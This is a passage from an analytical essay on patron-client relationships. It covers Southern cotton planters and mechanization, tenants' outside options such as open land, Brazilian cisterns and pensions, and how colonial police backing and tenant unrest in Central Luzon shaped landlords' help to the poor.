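Cotton planters in the US South kept similar ties with their workers until the mid-twentieth century. *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), by the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, lists what planters provided, including credit, housing, medical care, help in old age, speaking to the legal authorities on workers' behalf and "carrying the tenant through a poor season." Alston and Ferrie emphasize protection from physical violence, since workers, especially Black workers, lacked civil rights.

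In an earlier article, *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993), Alston and Ferrie explained this help as one side of an unwritten contract. In return, workers gave faithful service, and planters spent less on supervising them and replacing those who left. In terms of the calculation above, it was expensive to replace a reliable worker who knew the farm.

Planters also kept others from offering the same help. In a review for the Independent Institute, the historian J. Morgan Kousser summarizes the book's argument that Southern members of Congress opposed covering farm workers under the Social Security Act in the 1930s. In 1943 they helped slash the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent money to struggling tenants and tried to get them better contracts. A tenant with a federal pension or loan would have had less reason to be loyal. The planters'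 need for workers therefore gave them reason both to help the workers and to keep them dependent on that help.

The mechanical cotton picker, on sale from 1948, removed much of planters' need for workers. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) estimates harvesting costs by region. In the Mississippi Delta in 1949, picking a pound of cotton cost 9.4 cents by machine and 11.8 cents by hand, in 1960 prices. By 1964, the costs had fallen to 5.6 and 7.7 cents. According to Alston and Ferrie, planters then no longer gained anything from looking after their workers. They could leave the cost to the public, and their representatives stopped blocking federal welfare.

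Kousser doubts that mechanization explains so much. Probably nobody knows how common or how generous the planters' help was, and if most workers got little, there was not much of a guarantee to lose. He suggests planters may simply have wanted to keep wages low. Corporate farms in California also fought federal interference, although they hired migrants and gave them no such protection. The timing doesn't fit well either. Congress extended Social Security to farm workers in 1950, 1954 and 1956, but Grove and Heinicke found that growers in the Southeast still picked almost entirely by hand throughout the 1950s. Southern politics was also changing for other reasons. Cities were growing, farming had become more varied, and nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

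Some landlords began replacing their tenants long before the mechanical cotton picker arrived. Whatley, in *Labor for the Picking*, attributes this to the Depression and to New Deal farm policy, which made rights in land more valuable without securing tenants a share. Landlords turned to wage laborers and to machines for preharvest work. Evidently a government program, as well as an invention, can reduce a patron's need for a particular client.

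The workers may have left first. Many moved to better-paid jobs in the cities, and some growers said they bought machines because they could not find pickers. In that case, the clients ended the relationship. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 percent to machines.

Grove and Heinicke reversed this conclusion with better cost figures for 12 states from 1949 to 1964. In most of their estimates, cheaper machine harvesting accounts for between 47 and 65 percent of the decline, although one version of the model gives only 10 percent. Hand picking also fell sharply in the years when the government paid growers to take land out of cotton. The picking wage fell by 31 percent after inflation, whereas a shortage of pickers should have raised it. This is the strongest sign that planters' demand for workers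 was falling faster than workers were leaving. The data cover the whole cotton belt, including western states that had never had the plantation system, so they cannot show how much any planter cut his help to workers. But they fit the memory of Mae Bertha Carter, who lived on a farm when the machines came: "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

Planters mechanized at different speeds. The Hopson Plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, whereas Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, began machine picking only in the late 1950s. Grove and Heinicke think paternalism explains some of these delays. They cite a report that certain plantation operators kept their workers when they bought machines and let the numbers fall as people left. Those operators may have felt that they owed their workers something. They may also have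 still needed them, because until the late 1950s it was best to thin and weed cotton by hand, and a planter who no longer needed a family for the October harvest might still need it for this work in May.

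## What else the client can turn to

An outside option is what a person could get elsewhere if the relationship ended, such as the city jobs that drew cotton workers away from Southern plantations. A client may be able to move away, find a rival patron, draw on a public program such as a pension, or live on his own resources. Any of these options might make his patron treat him better or lead him to do without a patron.

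### How an alternative changes the bargain

The landlord in the earlier example leaves his tenant 40 baskets of rice a year and keeps the rest. The plot yields 90 baskets on average, so the landlord averages 50. If the tenant could live somewhere else, the value of that option is what he would have there each year after the cost of moving.

| What the tenant could get elsewhere | If the plot would then lie empty | If another family would farm it for 40 |
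|---|---|---|
| 30 baskets | He stays and keeps 40 | He stays and keeps 40 |
| 60 baskets | The landlord lets him keep 60 | He leaves |
| 95 baskets | He leaves | He leaves |

A tenant who could get only 30 baskets elsewhere cannot credibly threaten to leave, but those baskets would help feed his family if the landlord abandoned him. If the tenant could get 60 baskets elsewhere, a landlord with nobody else to farm the plot has to match the offer, and still keeps an average of 30. A landlord with another family waiting lets the tenant go. No landlord can match an offer of 95 baskets, because the plot produces less than that.

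A better alternative therefore improves the client's terms only when the patron needs this particular client and can match the alternative. Otherwise, it either leaves the terms unchanged or ends the relationship.

### Open land and its closing

In precolonial Southeast Asia, a cultivator who disliked his chief's demands could often take his family to empty land. Chiefs were short of people, so his leaving weakened the chief.

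Leaving was hardest after a failed harvest, when people most needed to go. A family clearing forest had to eat until the first crop came in, and by then it had used up the rice it would have taken along. Open land therefore did little for people already starving. If it protected them, it did so before they reached that point, because a chief knew that anyone he didn't help in a bad year could leave after the next good one.

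As the land filled up, tenants had worse alternatives, and landlords could choose among other families for their plots. A tenant who could once have had 60 baskets on new land might now find only 30 elsewhere, so his landlord could cut his share well below 40 before the tenant would leave. This is roughly what happened around San Ricardo.

People can also lose access to open land without any growth in population. Moss's *Pastoralism in Central Sardinia* describes a hill community of 3,500 people where public land became private property in the late nineteenth century. At about the same time, a dairy-processing industry arrived on the island. Shepherds now needed the village's landowners both to get pasture and to market what their animals produced, so the landowners could draw them into patronage ties. A shepherd who loses the use of common pasture becomes more dependent even if his flock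 and skill are unchanged.

### When patrons compete

Villagers in Pertosa, in southern Italy, gained more alternatives to the local landowners after the Second World War. *Politics and Social Change*, an anthropological account of the village up to 1965, reports that patrons had been few before then and that most peasants and artisans had none. Those who had a patron could offer little beyond deference, which the landowners already received from others. By 1965 most of the men spent most of their working lives elsewhere, as far away as Milan, Munich and Nottingham, and peasants no longer depended on the landowners for land and work.

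Peasants still wanted help with officials, but they could choose whom to ask. Doctors, teachers and other professionals can write to a ministry as well as a landowner can, and in Pertosa a new professional class competed with the gentry to provide this help. National parties rewarded local leaders according to the votes they could deliver, so peasants could play one notable off against another to get the best terms. The landowners also lost their hold on the village council. For the last three years of the 1961–1965 administration they had nobody on its executive, and the richest of them received his first tax assessment based on his true income.

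Besides emigration and new jobs, changes within the Christian Democratic party contributed to the landowners' political decline. From 1954 Amintore Fanfani, the party's general secretary, built up its own offices to free it from local notables. *Politics and Social Change* warns against explaining that decline by the landowners' economic losses alone.

The peasants gained from all this, but their ties to patrons became vaguer, did not last as long, and often covered only one kind of favor. A lawyer who obtains a permit for a peasant this year has not promised to help if next year's harvest fails. Competition seems to have improved the terms of each favor more than it strengthened any guarantee of subsistence, although people with wages from Milan also needed that guarantee less. Even when there are many patrons, they do not always compete, as tenants in Central Luzon found in the 1930s.

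Parents who want a local patron's help may ask him to be godfather, so baptism records can show how much villagers value him. *Upland Families, Elites and Communities* uses this kind of evidence for Tomaj, a village in what is now Slovenia. Over the nineteenth century the villagers made more contacts with the outside world and depended less on local notables, and godparents from outside the family lost their earlier role. The Černes, a family with a line of village mayors, had also stopped needing their neighbors' support to confirm their standing. Both sides had alternatives, so it is hard to say which let the tie lapse. Godparent choices are also an imperfect measure of patronage, because the custom of choosing relatives is fairly recent in Catholic Europe and may have spread for other reasons.

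### An alternative that depends on other people

Poor people can also try to replace patronage with a fairer distribution of income, but nobody can do that alone. Pellicer, Wegner and colleagues (2021), in *Poor people's beliefs and the dynamics of clientelism*, model a person who must either accept a transfer *T* from a patron or support a campaign for redistribution. He chooses the patron if

(1 − *p*) × *T* > *g* × *D* × (1 + *u*).

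Here *p* is the client's estimate of the campaign's chance of success, *g* is how much he thinks his own support would add to that chance, *D* is the income he would gain if the campaign succeeded, and *u* is how strongly he regards the inequality as unjust. The factor (1 − *p*) appears because he receives the patron's transfer only if the campaign fails.

Suppose the campaign's success would bring a client 50 baskets a year, and he thinks his support would raise its chances by one percentage point. If he thinks the campaign is hopeless without him and the inequality does not trouble him, *p* and *u* are both zero, and the patron can win him over with just over half a basket. If he minds the inequality enough to raise *u* to 1, the patron must offer just over one basket. If he also gives the campaign an even chance, the patron must offer just over two. These amounts are small because each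 person's support adds little to the campaign's chances, even though all of them would gain a great deal if it succeeded.

In the model, people who expect no change come to accept inequality, because resenting what they cannot change is painful. Patrons can then win them over with smaller transfers, so more of them become clients and change becomes even less likely. In the extreme case, everyone is a client. Pellicer and colleagues argue that this cycle can be broken if information flows better within a community. Some people then support redistribution, and those who remain clients get larger transfers because they no longer think the inequality is fair.

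The model has only one patron and leaves out elections, so it is little help in understanding a place like Pertosa. Its psychology may also be too simple. The poor farmers of Sedaka thought protest was useless but liked the idea of land reform, so they had apparently not come to see the arrangement as fair. In the formula, they would have a low *p* and a high *u*, and a patron would have to pay them more than he would pay people who accepted their position.

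### Water tanks in northeast Brazil

The best evidence on self-reliance comes from a randomized trial in the dry interior of northeast Brazil, where poor households often ask local politicians for help. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, gave some of these households a concrete cistern that collects rain from the roof and holds up to 16,000 liters. It can also store water delivered by truck, so it is useful even in a drought. A Brazilian network of nongovernmental organizations built the cisterns for about $1,000 each. Households paid nothing, and local politicians had no say in who received one.

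The sample was 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water or a cistern, in 425 neighborhoods across 40 municipalities. Because neighbors often share water, Bobonis and colleagues randomly assigned whole neighborhoods. They assigned 189 neighborhoods (615 households) to receive cisterns and 236 (693 households) to a control group. They interviewed adults just after the October 2012 municipal elections and again a year later. The region was going through its worst drought in fifty years.

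Many control households soon got cisterns anyway, because the federal government unexpectedly expanded its own program. By late 2012, 67.5 percent of treatment households and 20.2 percent of control households had one. A year later the figures were 90.8 and 65.3 percent. Bobonis and colleagues still compared the groups as originally assigned, which preserves the randomization but probably understates the effect of having a cistern.

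Requests in the table are for private benefits, such as medicine or a water delivery, and the figures combine both years. "Regular contacts" are people who talked with a local politician at least once a month before the campaign began. They made up 18.4 percent of respondents and were the most likely to have a lasting relationship with a patron.

| Outcome | Control group | Change in the cistern group |
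|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for something | 17.7% | −3.0 points |
| Asked for something other than water | 14.6% | −2.7 points |
| Regular contacts who asked for something | 28.5% | −10.9 points |
| Regular contacts who asked and received it | 16.9% | −6.2 points |

Among everyone else, the cisterns had no detectable effect on requests. Overall, requests fell about as much in 2013, when there was no local election, as in 2012. People also asked for fewer things unrelated to water, perhaps because a family that spends less effort and money on water can cope better with other troubles. The cistern group reported fewer symptoms of depression and better health.

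To measure votes, Bobonis and colleagues matched respondents to their assigned electronic voting machines, then compared machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of people from the cistern group. In the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running again, each additional person from that group meant about 0.10 fewer votes for the mayor, or a 10-percentage-point drop in a person's probability of voting for him. Challengers gained about as many votes as the mayor lost, and turnout hardly changed.

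The electoral estimate is less secure than the one for requests. The ballot is secret, so the researchers had only vote totals for each voting machine, and they had to adjust for relatives and neighbors whom the cisterns might also have influenced. The effect was statistically significant without this adjustment, but its size depends on the adjustment. When they added municipalities where the mayor was not running and counted votes for his group's candidate, the drop was 7.6 points and the evidence was weaker.

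A cistern changed more votes than requests. Bobonis and colleagues compare the relationship to insurance, in which a vote is the premium and a request is a claim. Many people pay premiums in a year when they make no claim. Similarly, a family that gains its own protection against drought can stop giving its vote in return for help, even if it had not planned to ask for anything that year.

The researchers also looked for other reasons why the mayors lost votes. Politicians visited both groups equally often and offered them campaign handouts at similar rates. People with cisterns did not think their mayor was less honest or competent. The trial provided only about 14 cisterns per municipality, and the municipalities had an average of 49,000 people, so politicians had little reason to change their strategy. For the same reason, we cannot predict from the trial what a mayor would do if thousands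 of his clients became less dependent at once. He might offer them more or turn to buying votes at election time.

People in regular contact with politicians received fewer favors from them in the cistern group than in the control group, but the cisterns improved people's health and mood. The trial found no sign that politicians offered these contacts better terms to keep them as clients. It therefore supports the idea that self-reliance makes patrons less necessary, but not the idea that it makes them more generous.

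### Pensions, benefits and the people who hand them out

A public program can do the same if the client can get into it without a patron. In the Italian village of Pertosa, clients usually needed one. As the state offered more benefits, villagers had more forms to prepare and more officials to persuade, so they looked for someone influential to recommend them. Landowners who had lost their hold over land kept part of their power by becoming brokers. One schoolteacher remarked that the only thing children learned there was to find somebody to recommend them.

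The governing party had reason to keep matters this way because it wanted votes in return for its spending. *Politics and Social Change* quotes the anthropologist Alex Weingrod (1968), who argued in *Patrons, Patronage, and Political Parties* that the "politics of development" was a central cause of the growth of party patronage. Villagers' beliefs also helped preserve the system. They attributed a person's success to his patron's influence and his failure to the patron's weakness. Even an official famous for his honesty did not change these beliefs. One villager explained that the man was making himself such a nuisance to the party that it would have to promote him to get rid of him.

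The cistern survey suggests that cash transfers had not replaced patrons in northeast Brazil by 2012. Bolsa Família, a federal payment to poor families, had been running for about nine years, and the survey drew its households from the federal registry of people eligible for such programs. Even so, 21.3 percent of respondents asked a candidate for a private benefit that year. About a third of the requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. A small monthly payment helps with regular expenses, but it won't cover an operation or bring a water truck to a remote house. The survey cannot show how many more people would have asked for help without Bolsa Família, so the program may have weakened patrons without replacing them.

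Mayors also still controlled much of what people needed. Brazil's municipalities deliver many public services, mostly with money from higher levels of government, and local politicians have considerable discretion over who gets help. In 2013, 3.9 percent of the control group received a private benefit from a politician in office, and only 0.4 percent received one from a politician out of office. National spending can give a mayor more to trade when it goes through him, but a payment made directly to families under fixed rules gives him much less.

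Pensions may do more than other transfers for the people patrons have least reason to help, because payments start at about the age when a worker loses his value to the landlord. Patrons also have a motive to oppose pensions, as Southern planters did in the United States. Bobonis and colleagues build on a model by Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal in which politicians, for much the same reason, undermine policies that would help the poor.

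### Rights that make a client expensive

A law can also give clients rights against the patron himself. On the sugar estates of northeast Brazil, many workers, known as *moradores*, lived on the planter's land. They worked in the cane in return for a house and often a plot for food crops. Brazil's rural labor statute of 1963 extended the minimum wage, paid holidays and compensation for dismissal to farm workers, and gave job security to those with more than ten years' service. In the following years, planters expelled large numbers of moradores. Many settled on the edges of nearby towns and returned to cut cane as day laborers, often without the registration that would have entitled them to the new benefits.

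The law could have caused this even if the planters had no ill will toward the workers. Suppose a resident worker brings a planter 10 baskets a year more than he costs. If a new law adds 15 baskets a year to his cost, the planter loses 5 a year by keeping him. The worker is as useful as before, but the planter now does better to evict him and hire labor by the day. A right to compensation gives the planter another reason to evict him early, before he has built up many years of service.

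There are other explanations. Planters had begun to take over the workers' food plots before 1963, because sugar was selling well and they wanted the land for cane. Demand for Brazilian sugar rose further after the United States stopped buying from Cuba in 1960. Trucks made it easier to bring in workers from the towns each morning. Peasant leagues and rural unions had also grown quickly since the mid-1950s, and planters may have wanted to get rid of organized workers. After the military coup of 1964, the unions were much less able to resist.

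The value of the land can explain why a planter would want the food plot back, but not why he would rehire the same man without registering him. The planter's wish to avoid the cost of the new rights explains that better. But evictions had begun before the law, so it cannot explain them all, and a government willing to enforce it could have made unregistered labor expensive too. The law probably made a resident worker more expensive to keep when his plot was already becoming more valuable to the planter, and the coup then made it safer to send him away.

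A client keeps his pension or cistern if the patron turns him out, so it improves his alternatives to the relationship. The moradores' new rights applied only while an employer formally employed them. Such rights can improve a client's terms if the patron cannot easily dismiss him or hire others outside the law, but otherwise they can lead to his eviction.

### Whether an exit protects those who stay

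A client's good outside option can weaken a patron's reason to help. In the earlier calculation, a patron spent 30 baskets to carry a client through a bad year because the client's later service was worth 90 to him, assuming the client stayed. If the client has a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, the expected service is worth about 43 baskets, and the patron still gains by helping. At one in five, it is worth about 26, and the patron does better to refuse. The patron breaks even when the chance is one in six.

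The risk that clients will leave may be part of why patrons so often bind them with debt. A landlord who lends rice has a claim on a tenant who might otherwise move after the next good harvest. That claim makes it safer for the landlord to help, and the loan can protect the tenant from hunger. But the debt also makes it harder for the tenant to leave, so he can lose his bargaining power.

On balance, outside options protect clients mainly by making patrons less necessary. They can also make a patron more generous, as open land probably did in Southeast Asia, but only while he needs the client and the alternative is good enough that the client might leave. The alternative also has to remain available during the disaster that makes people need help. A drought that ruins one landlord's tenants may leave his neighbor with no rice to spare, and a starving family cannot easily clear new land. A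 pension funded by taxes from the whole country is much more likely to arrive.

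## Local pressure on patrons and outside backing for them

A client who cannot leave his patron may still be able to punish him through local sanctions, the penalties that neighbors or clients impose on a patron who fails in his duties. These range from gossip to revolt. James Scott argues that they work only while the patron's position depends on local approval. A patron with outside backing, from a state or other distant power, can ignore them.

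### What neighbors can do to a rich man

Where land is short, villagers tend to assume that one family's gain is another's loss. *The Politics of Survival* (1973), a study of how Southeast Asian peasants responded to colonial change, treats this assumption as usually realistic and as part of the reason villagers press the rich to share. They expect a man with a full storehouse to lend rice in the hungry months, give generously at weddings and funerals, and accept offices that cost more than they pay. In many villages of southern Mexico and Guatemala, men took turns paying for a saint's feast, which could cost a year's income or more.

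A rich man who gives to others earns respect, and neighbors who respect him are more likely to help with his harvest, repay his loans and keep an eye on his fields. If he stops giving, he can lose their respect and help as gossip spreads. In the Malaysian village of Scott's *Weapons of the Weak*, the poor mocked stingy men behind their backs, and sacks of rice left in the fields sometimes disappeared. Tenants in Central Luzon went further, raiding storehouses, carting off the harvest before the landlord could take his share, and burning cane fields.

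Suppose carrying a tenant through a bad year would cost a landlord 30 baskets of rice, and refusing would cost him 45 in thefts, unpaid debts and lost favors. He does better to help. If hiring guards would cost 35 baskets, helping is still cheaper. But if the government sends police to protect him, and he pays only 5 baskets' worth of hospitality for the officers, he saves 25 baskets by refusing. Rich men had always been able to hire armed men, but under colonial rule the public paid for much of the force that protected them.

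### How colonial rule freed landlords

Before colonial rule, Southeast Asian notables had little reliable support from higher authorities, and their people could often move to empty land. In Scott's account, this changed partly because colonial governments registered land and let courts enforce debts and evictions. Peasants in many places believed that the crop belonged to whoever grew it and that anyone else had to earn a share by helping the grower, but a legal title gave the landlord his share whether or not he helped.

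Landlords relied on the police to enforce their title to land. According to *The Politics of Survival*, landlords in Central Luzon had the constabulary, a national police force, virtually at their disposal, though they also needed their own guards. In Lower Burma, the police were less useful to landowners, who could instead call on Indian irregulars against Burmese cultivators.

An owner with a secure title could also live elsewhere. Manolo Tinio made his home in the provincial capital and left San Ricardo largely to overseers. A landlord who rarely visits the village hears little of its gossip and does not have to face a hungry family at his door. The family goes to the overseer instead, who has orders to follow and may have no authority to lend.

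Tenants also owed taxes that did not fall with the harvest. Scott emphasized the head taxes of colonial Burma and Vietnam, which were fixed sums of money. For the half-share tenant in the earlier example, a tax worth 5 baskets takes a tenth of the rice he keeps in a good year and a fifth in a bad one, when his family is already short of food.

Tax collection also weakened one of the offices through which villages had made use of prominent men. In Cochinchina, in southern Vietnam, the colonial government gave the head of the village council such expensive duties that few prominent villagers would take the post. The post lost prestige as it became a burden on the other villagers, and it offered little profit until about 1910. The canton chief, a step higher in the administration, had better chances to enrich himself.

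Growing for export exposed landlords and tenants to prices set far away. After a poor local harvest, a farmer could once expect a better price for any rice he had to sell, but on a world market his crop and its price could both fall in the same year. Exports also changed how landlords managed their estates. *Agrarian Unrest and Peasant Organizations* (Huizer, 1972) links favorable tax terms for Philippine exports to the United States with larger holdings and more businesslike management of new plantations, which altered the old ties between landlord and tenant.

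In the early 1930s, rice prices fell by half or more in the main exporting regions. At half the price, a tenant who had sold 5 baskets of rice to pay his tax had to sell 10. Landlords were in trouble too, especially those who had borrowed. In Lower Burma, Burmese landowners and moneylenders were losing out to Indian financiers, while Burmese laborers and tenants competed with unemployed Indians who had come from the towns. Some patrons may therefore have stopped helping because they could no longer afford to, rather than because the police had made it safe to stop. The two explanations are hard to separate in a depression.

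The loss of outside backing is a better test. When landlords fled the countryside during the Japanese occupation in the Second World War, rents fell in Central Luzon, Lower Burma and the Mekong Delta. This fits Scott's argument, but rents may have fallen simply because landlords who had fled couldn't collect them. In India, where landlords stayed, *The Politics of Survival* reports that large owners became more lenient with tenants and more cautious about buying machines after left-wing parties won state elections and the police stopped backing landowners. It attributes this to the owners' need for local goodwill, but fear of land reform could have had the same effect.

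### Central Luzon before the war

Central Luzon has the fullest record of landlords withdrawing help and of how tenants responded. The Philippines was an American colony until 1935 and then a self-governing commonwealth under American rule. According to *The Philippine Rice Share Tenancy Act*, the share tenancy rate in 1939 was 66.3 percent in Nueva Ecija, the province that includes San Ricardo, 64.6 percent in Pampanga and 62.2 percent in Bulacan. Kerkvliet, whose research later became *The Huk Rebellion* (1977), counted reports of unrest in a Manila newspaper from 1930 to 1940 and found the most in these three provinces. The number of reports rose over the decade, though he counted a strike by hundreds of people the same as one burned field.

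At San Ricardo, tenants lost small favors as well as the rice loans. General Tinio had let them take home handfuls of rice for their chickens and ducks. His son stopped this, gave less at baptisms, and had overseers watch which fallen grain people picked up after the harvest. Tenants also lost the rent-free first year or two they had once been given while clearing a plot, because by the 1940s there was little land left to clear.

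By January 1940 several thousand tenants in Nueva Ecija were making joint demands on more than 50 landlords. Most of the tenants belonged to the KPMP, a national peasant union.

| General Tinio's practice | What changed | Tenants' demand in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice loans without interest | Ended by the early 1930s; interest on rice in the area reached 150 percent by the late 1930s | Five sacks of unhusked rice per sack of seed planted, without interest |
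| Free handfuls of rice for poultry | Ended | Free rations during harvest and threshing |
| Landlord paid for seed and transplanting | Tenants and landlords across the province quarreled over expenses | Equal shares of planting and cutting costs; landlord to pay for irrigation |
| Unwritten obligations | Written contracts, which the law let landlords limit to one year | Reinstatement of tenants dismissed in 1938–39 |

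In much of this list, the tenants asked landlords to resume the help the general had provided. But they also wanted landlords to bargain with the tenants' union, which would have made it harder for any landlord to end that help on his own.

The tenants' protests had begun soon after the loans stopped. In the early 1930s, some San Ricardo tenants beat an overseer who had repeatedly refused them rice for their chickens. In July and August 1932, the season when tenants usually borrowed, tenants on four estates in Nueva Ecija went on strike for loans that their landlords had refused. The long delay before open revolt therefore counts less against Scott's argument than it first appeared to, because tenants reacted quickly to the loss of credit but took years to organize beyond a single estate.

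The government's main response was the Rice Share Tenancy Act of 1933, which required written contracts but left enforcement to municipal governments, none of which enforced it. A 1936 amendment let the president put the law into effect, and in 1937 President Manuel Quezon did so throughout Central Luzon. Later amendments added some protections, but a contract still lasted only one year, so a landlord who disliked the terms could wait for the harvest and choose another tenant. By April 1939, landlords in Nueva Ecija had dismissed at least 4,000 tenants, mainly for insisting on the law. The constabulary removed those who would not leave, often by wrecking their houses.

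Tenants had little success with other parts of the state. The government set up an emergency loan fund after hungry peasants stormed buildings in several towns, but a landlord had to guarantee each loan, which excluded tenants whose landlords had evicted them. In November 1940 a KPMP leader complained that 95 percent of the tenancy cases filed the year before with the Court of Industrial Relations were still pending. Peasants near San Ricardo did win a case against a member of the Tinio family who claimed their homesteads, though people in Talavera remembered this as an exception. They won because they had been paying the taxes on the land.

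Quezon toured the provinces asking for patience, and in March 1939 he persuaded the legislature to provide 500,000 pesos for more constabulary in the three provinces and more staff at the Department of Justice. A tenant in Pampanga had already said that the constabulary "only serve the rich." In 1935 he and about 50 others had asked their landlord for monthly rice rations, small cash payments, guaranteed loans and free medical care. The landlord refused. He later called in the constabulary because someone had cut some sugarcane early, and they shot one of the tenants.

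### Rulers whom colonial governments kept in place

Scott argued that patron-client ties broke down most in the lowlands that colonial governments ruled directly. Elsewhere these governments ruled indirectly, leaving a sultan, prince or chief in office under their supervision. These rulers also had outside backing, often including soldiers, yet by Scott's account they kept more legitimacy than the landlords of the directly ruled lowlands. This suggests that outside backing alone does not free the powerful from local pressure.

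The effect of outside backing probably depended on its terms. A colonial government kept a local ruler because people obeyed him, which saved it the expense of sending its own officials. A ruler who caused constant unrest was no longer worth keeping, so rulers still needed some local approval to keep their foreign support. A landowner's title, by contrast, did not depend on what his tenants thought of him.

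Indirect rule may also have left villages with more resources. In Vietnam, the French governed Cochinchina as a colony but kept the emperor and his officials in the protectorates of Annam and Tonkin. According to French figures in *The Politics of Survival*, communal land made up 25 percent of the cultivated area in Annam, 20 percent in Tonkin and 3 percent in Cochinchina. Villages set aside some of this land for widows and orphans and some to help the poor pay their taxes. But Popkin gives evidence that the better-off often took the common land for themselves, so these figures may not reflect what the poor received.

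Migration patterns suggest that northern society did offer some protection. From 1919 to 1934, about 15,000 northerners a year went south on official labor contracts, many from badly overcrowded provinces, but most returned, and on average only 3,250 a year stayed. The geographer Charles Robequain attributed this to malaria in Cochinchina and to a northern society that was poorer but more protective.

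The comparison is seriously flawed because much of Cochinchina was newly settled and so had few old villages whose customs could restrain a landlord. In Burma, the British governed both the delta and the Dry Zone directly, yet *The Politics of Survival* groups the older, more equal villages of the Dry Zone with those of Tonkin, and the newly settled delta with Cochinchina. The age of a village therefore seems to matter at least as much as who governed it.

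Indirect rule did not prevent revolt either. One of the largest uprisings of the Depression, in 1930 and 1931, took place in Annam, where the emperor still reigned but the French collected heavy taxes. Keeping a traditional ruler does little to protect peasants if the tax collector still takes the same amount after a failed harvest.

### What revolt achieved

Revolt is the most damaging local sanction for both sides. Four groups in or near Central Luzon attempted it between 1924 and 1935. The last was the Sakdalistas, a party that had won seats in the legislature in 1934 and brought out between 4,000 and 7,000 people in May 1935. Police and constabulary quickly put down all four revolts, often with help from informers, and none restored the old protections.

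Strikes and petitions sometimes won more, particularly when the owner had to consider public opinion. The government itself owned the Sabani estate in Nueva Ecija. When tenants there united in 1937, it sent soldiers but also promised to cut the rent from 33 to 25 percent of the crop. It then tried to introduce one-year contracts, and about 2,000 tenants went on strike. In 1938 Quezon endorsed selling them the land. Two years later they were still waiting for it, and the estate manager had banned meetings without his permission.

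The Huk rebellion, from about 1946 to 1954, was much larger. It took its name from the Hukbalahap, a guerrilla army that fought the Japanese and drew many of its leaders from the prewar peasant unions. According to Country Studies, veterans were less willing after the war to let landlords intimidate them. American forces had orders to disarm the guerrillas, but many guerrillas hid their weapons or fled to the mountains. A new peasant union allied with the Huks had as many as 500,000 members. The union mostly demanded better terms within the tenancy system, including lower interest and an end to unjust evictions. It also often asked for 60 percent of the crop, more than the even split that General Tinio had given.

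The government defeated the rebellion, but tenants may still have gained from it. In the 1960s, peasants in a Bulacan village told the researcher Akira Takahashi, whom Kerkvliet cites, that the Huks deserved much of the credit for whatever had improved. Eduardo Lachica's book on the movement and a review of it, *The Philippine Agrarian Crisis*, both conclude that later reforms fell far short of what peasants expected. A failed revolt can frighten landlords and governments into concessions, though these may well go to people who never took part.

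Those who suffered included Patricio del Rosario, a San Ricardo tenant who had once worked for General Tinio. He had cleared land for a series of landlords and spent all of the 1930s in debt. Landlords evicted him twice for organizing. In February 1946, while campaigning for a law to give tenants 60 percent of the harvest, he disappeared. Many people in Talavera believed that landlords had hired men to kill him.

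### Do broken ties explain peasant revolts?

According to *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009), Scott treats shared values as a cause of revolt. Peasants who believe they have a right to subsistence rebel when landlords and officials violate it. Thaxton (1977), in *The World Turned Downside Up*, objected that this makes peasants look like dependents who only want their masters back. Thaxton argued that Chinese peasants relied on their families and small groups of neighbors, and saw landlords as predators to approach only as a last resort. Landlords who lent grain in a famine could demand extra labor, a larger share of later crops, or even control over a daughter's marriage.

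Thaxton's marriage example comes from a 1959 novel, which is weak evidence of what landlords usually did. Thaxton also concedes that some tenants got rent reductions after poor harvests, and that this was customary in some rich grain-growing areas. Landlords recovered the loss, and more, in good years. That would make the help expensive, but a family facing starvation might still need it. The objection is stronger as an account of what peasants wanted, since they could accept a landlord's grain in a famine and still hope never to need it again.

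Tenants in Central Luzon seem to have wanted both security and more control. In 1933 some in Bulacan opposed written contracts because they did not want a purely contractual relationship with their landlords. Others joined unions and voted for Socialists, who won nine mayoral elections in Pampanga in 1940. Jesus Lava, a former Communist leader, told Kerkvliet that the slogan "Land for the Landless" came from the party and that the peasants only wanted a larger share.

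In *Changing times and agrarian unrest in the Philippines*, a thesis on the landlords of Nueva Ecija, Santiago disputes the claim that the decline of paternal ties was enough to cause the unrest. Kerkvliet's work is also not a fully independent test of Scott's theory, because Scott supervised the dissertation behind *The Huk Rebellion*, and Yamakawa (山川, 1978), in a Japanese review of the book, *フィリピンの農業・農民問題*, found that it adopted much of Scott's framework.

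Kerkvliet's own evidence also suggests that broken ties were not enough. In 1939 the sugar province of Negros Occidental had a tenancy rate of 68 percent, about as high as Pampanga's, and former Huk activists thought social and economic conditions in the two provinces were fairly similar. The Huks sent experienced organizers to Negros but won little support. The activists said this was because people there had not been through the same years of political struggle.

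Manila's workers had struck often in the 1930s, but they gave the rebellion little support either. Their strikes tended to win higher wages or bargaining rights, and newspapers seldom reported on the same factories again, while they reported on the same Central Luzon estates year after year. Tenants there had tried petitions, strikes, courts and elections, but landlords could still evict them with police help.

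## Affection, ritual kinship and the sense of duty

By 1940 a landlord in Central Luzon could evict a tenant with police help and soon find another family for the plot. A landlord who still fed his tenants after a failed harvest probably cared about them, felt he owed it to them, or wanted people to think well of him.

A patron who feels affection values the client's welfare for its own sake, and one with a sense of duty believes he ought to help even if he dislikes the client. Only these two motives can lead a patron to help in secret. A patron who cares only about his reputation for doing his duty has no reason to help when nobody will find out, or when he can ignore the people who do.

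Affection and duty also benefit different people. A landlord who helps the tenants he is fond of may let a quarrelsome one go hungry. If custom binds him, he will feed both, though perhaps no better than custom requires. Sympathy can even lead a patron to withdraw from his clients. His tenants' sad faces after the harvest bothered Manolo Tinio and helped persuade him to stop lending to them.

A little affection can be enough to make a patron help. In the earlier calculation, relief cost the patron 30 baskets of rice, and a machine had cut the value of the client's future service to 18. Helping would leave the patron 12 baskets worse off, so he helps if each basket the family receives is worth at least 0.4 of a basket to him. If the client will never work again, each basket must be worth a full basket to him. This is possible, since rice means more to a starving family than to a man with a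 full storehouse, but it takes much stronger affection. Help from a patron who still has some use for his client is therefore weak evidence of how he would treat a client who was no use to him.

### Godparents and debts of gratitude

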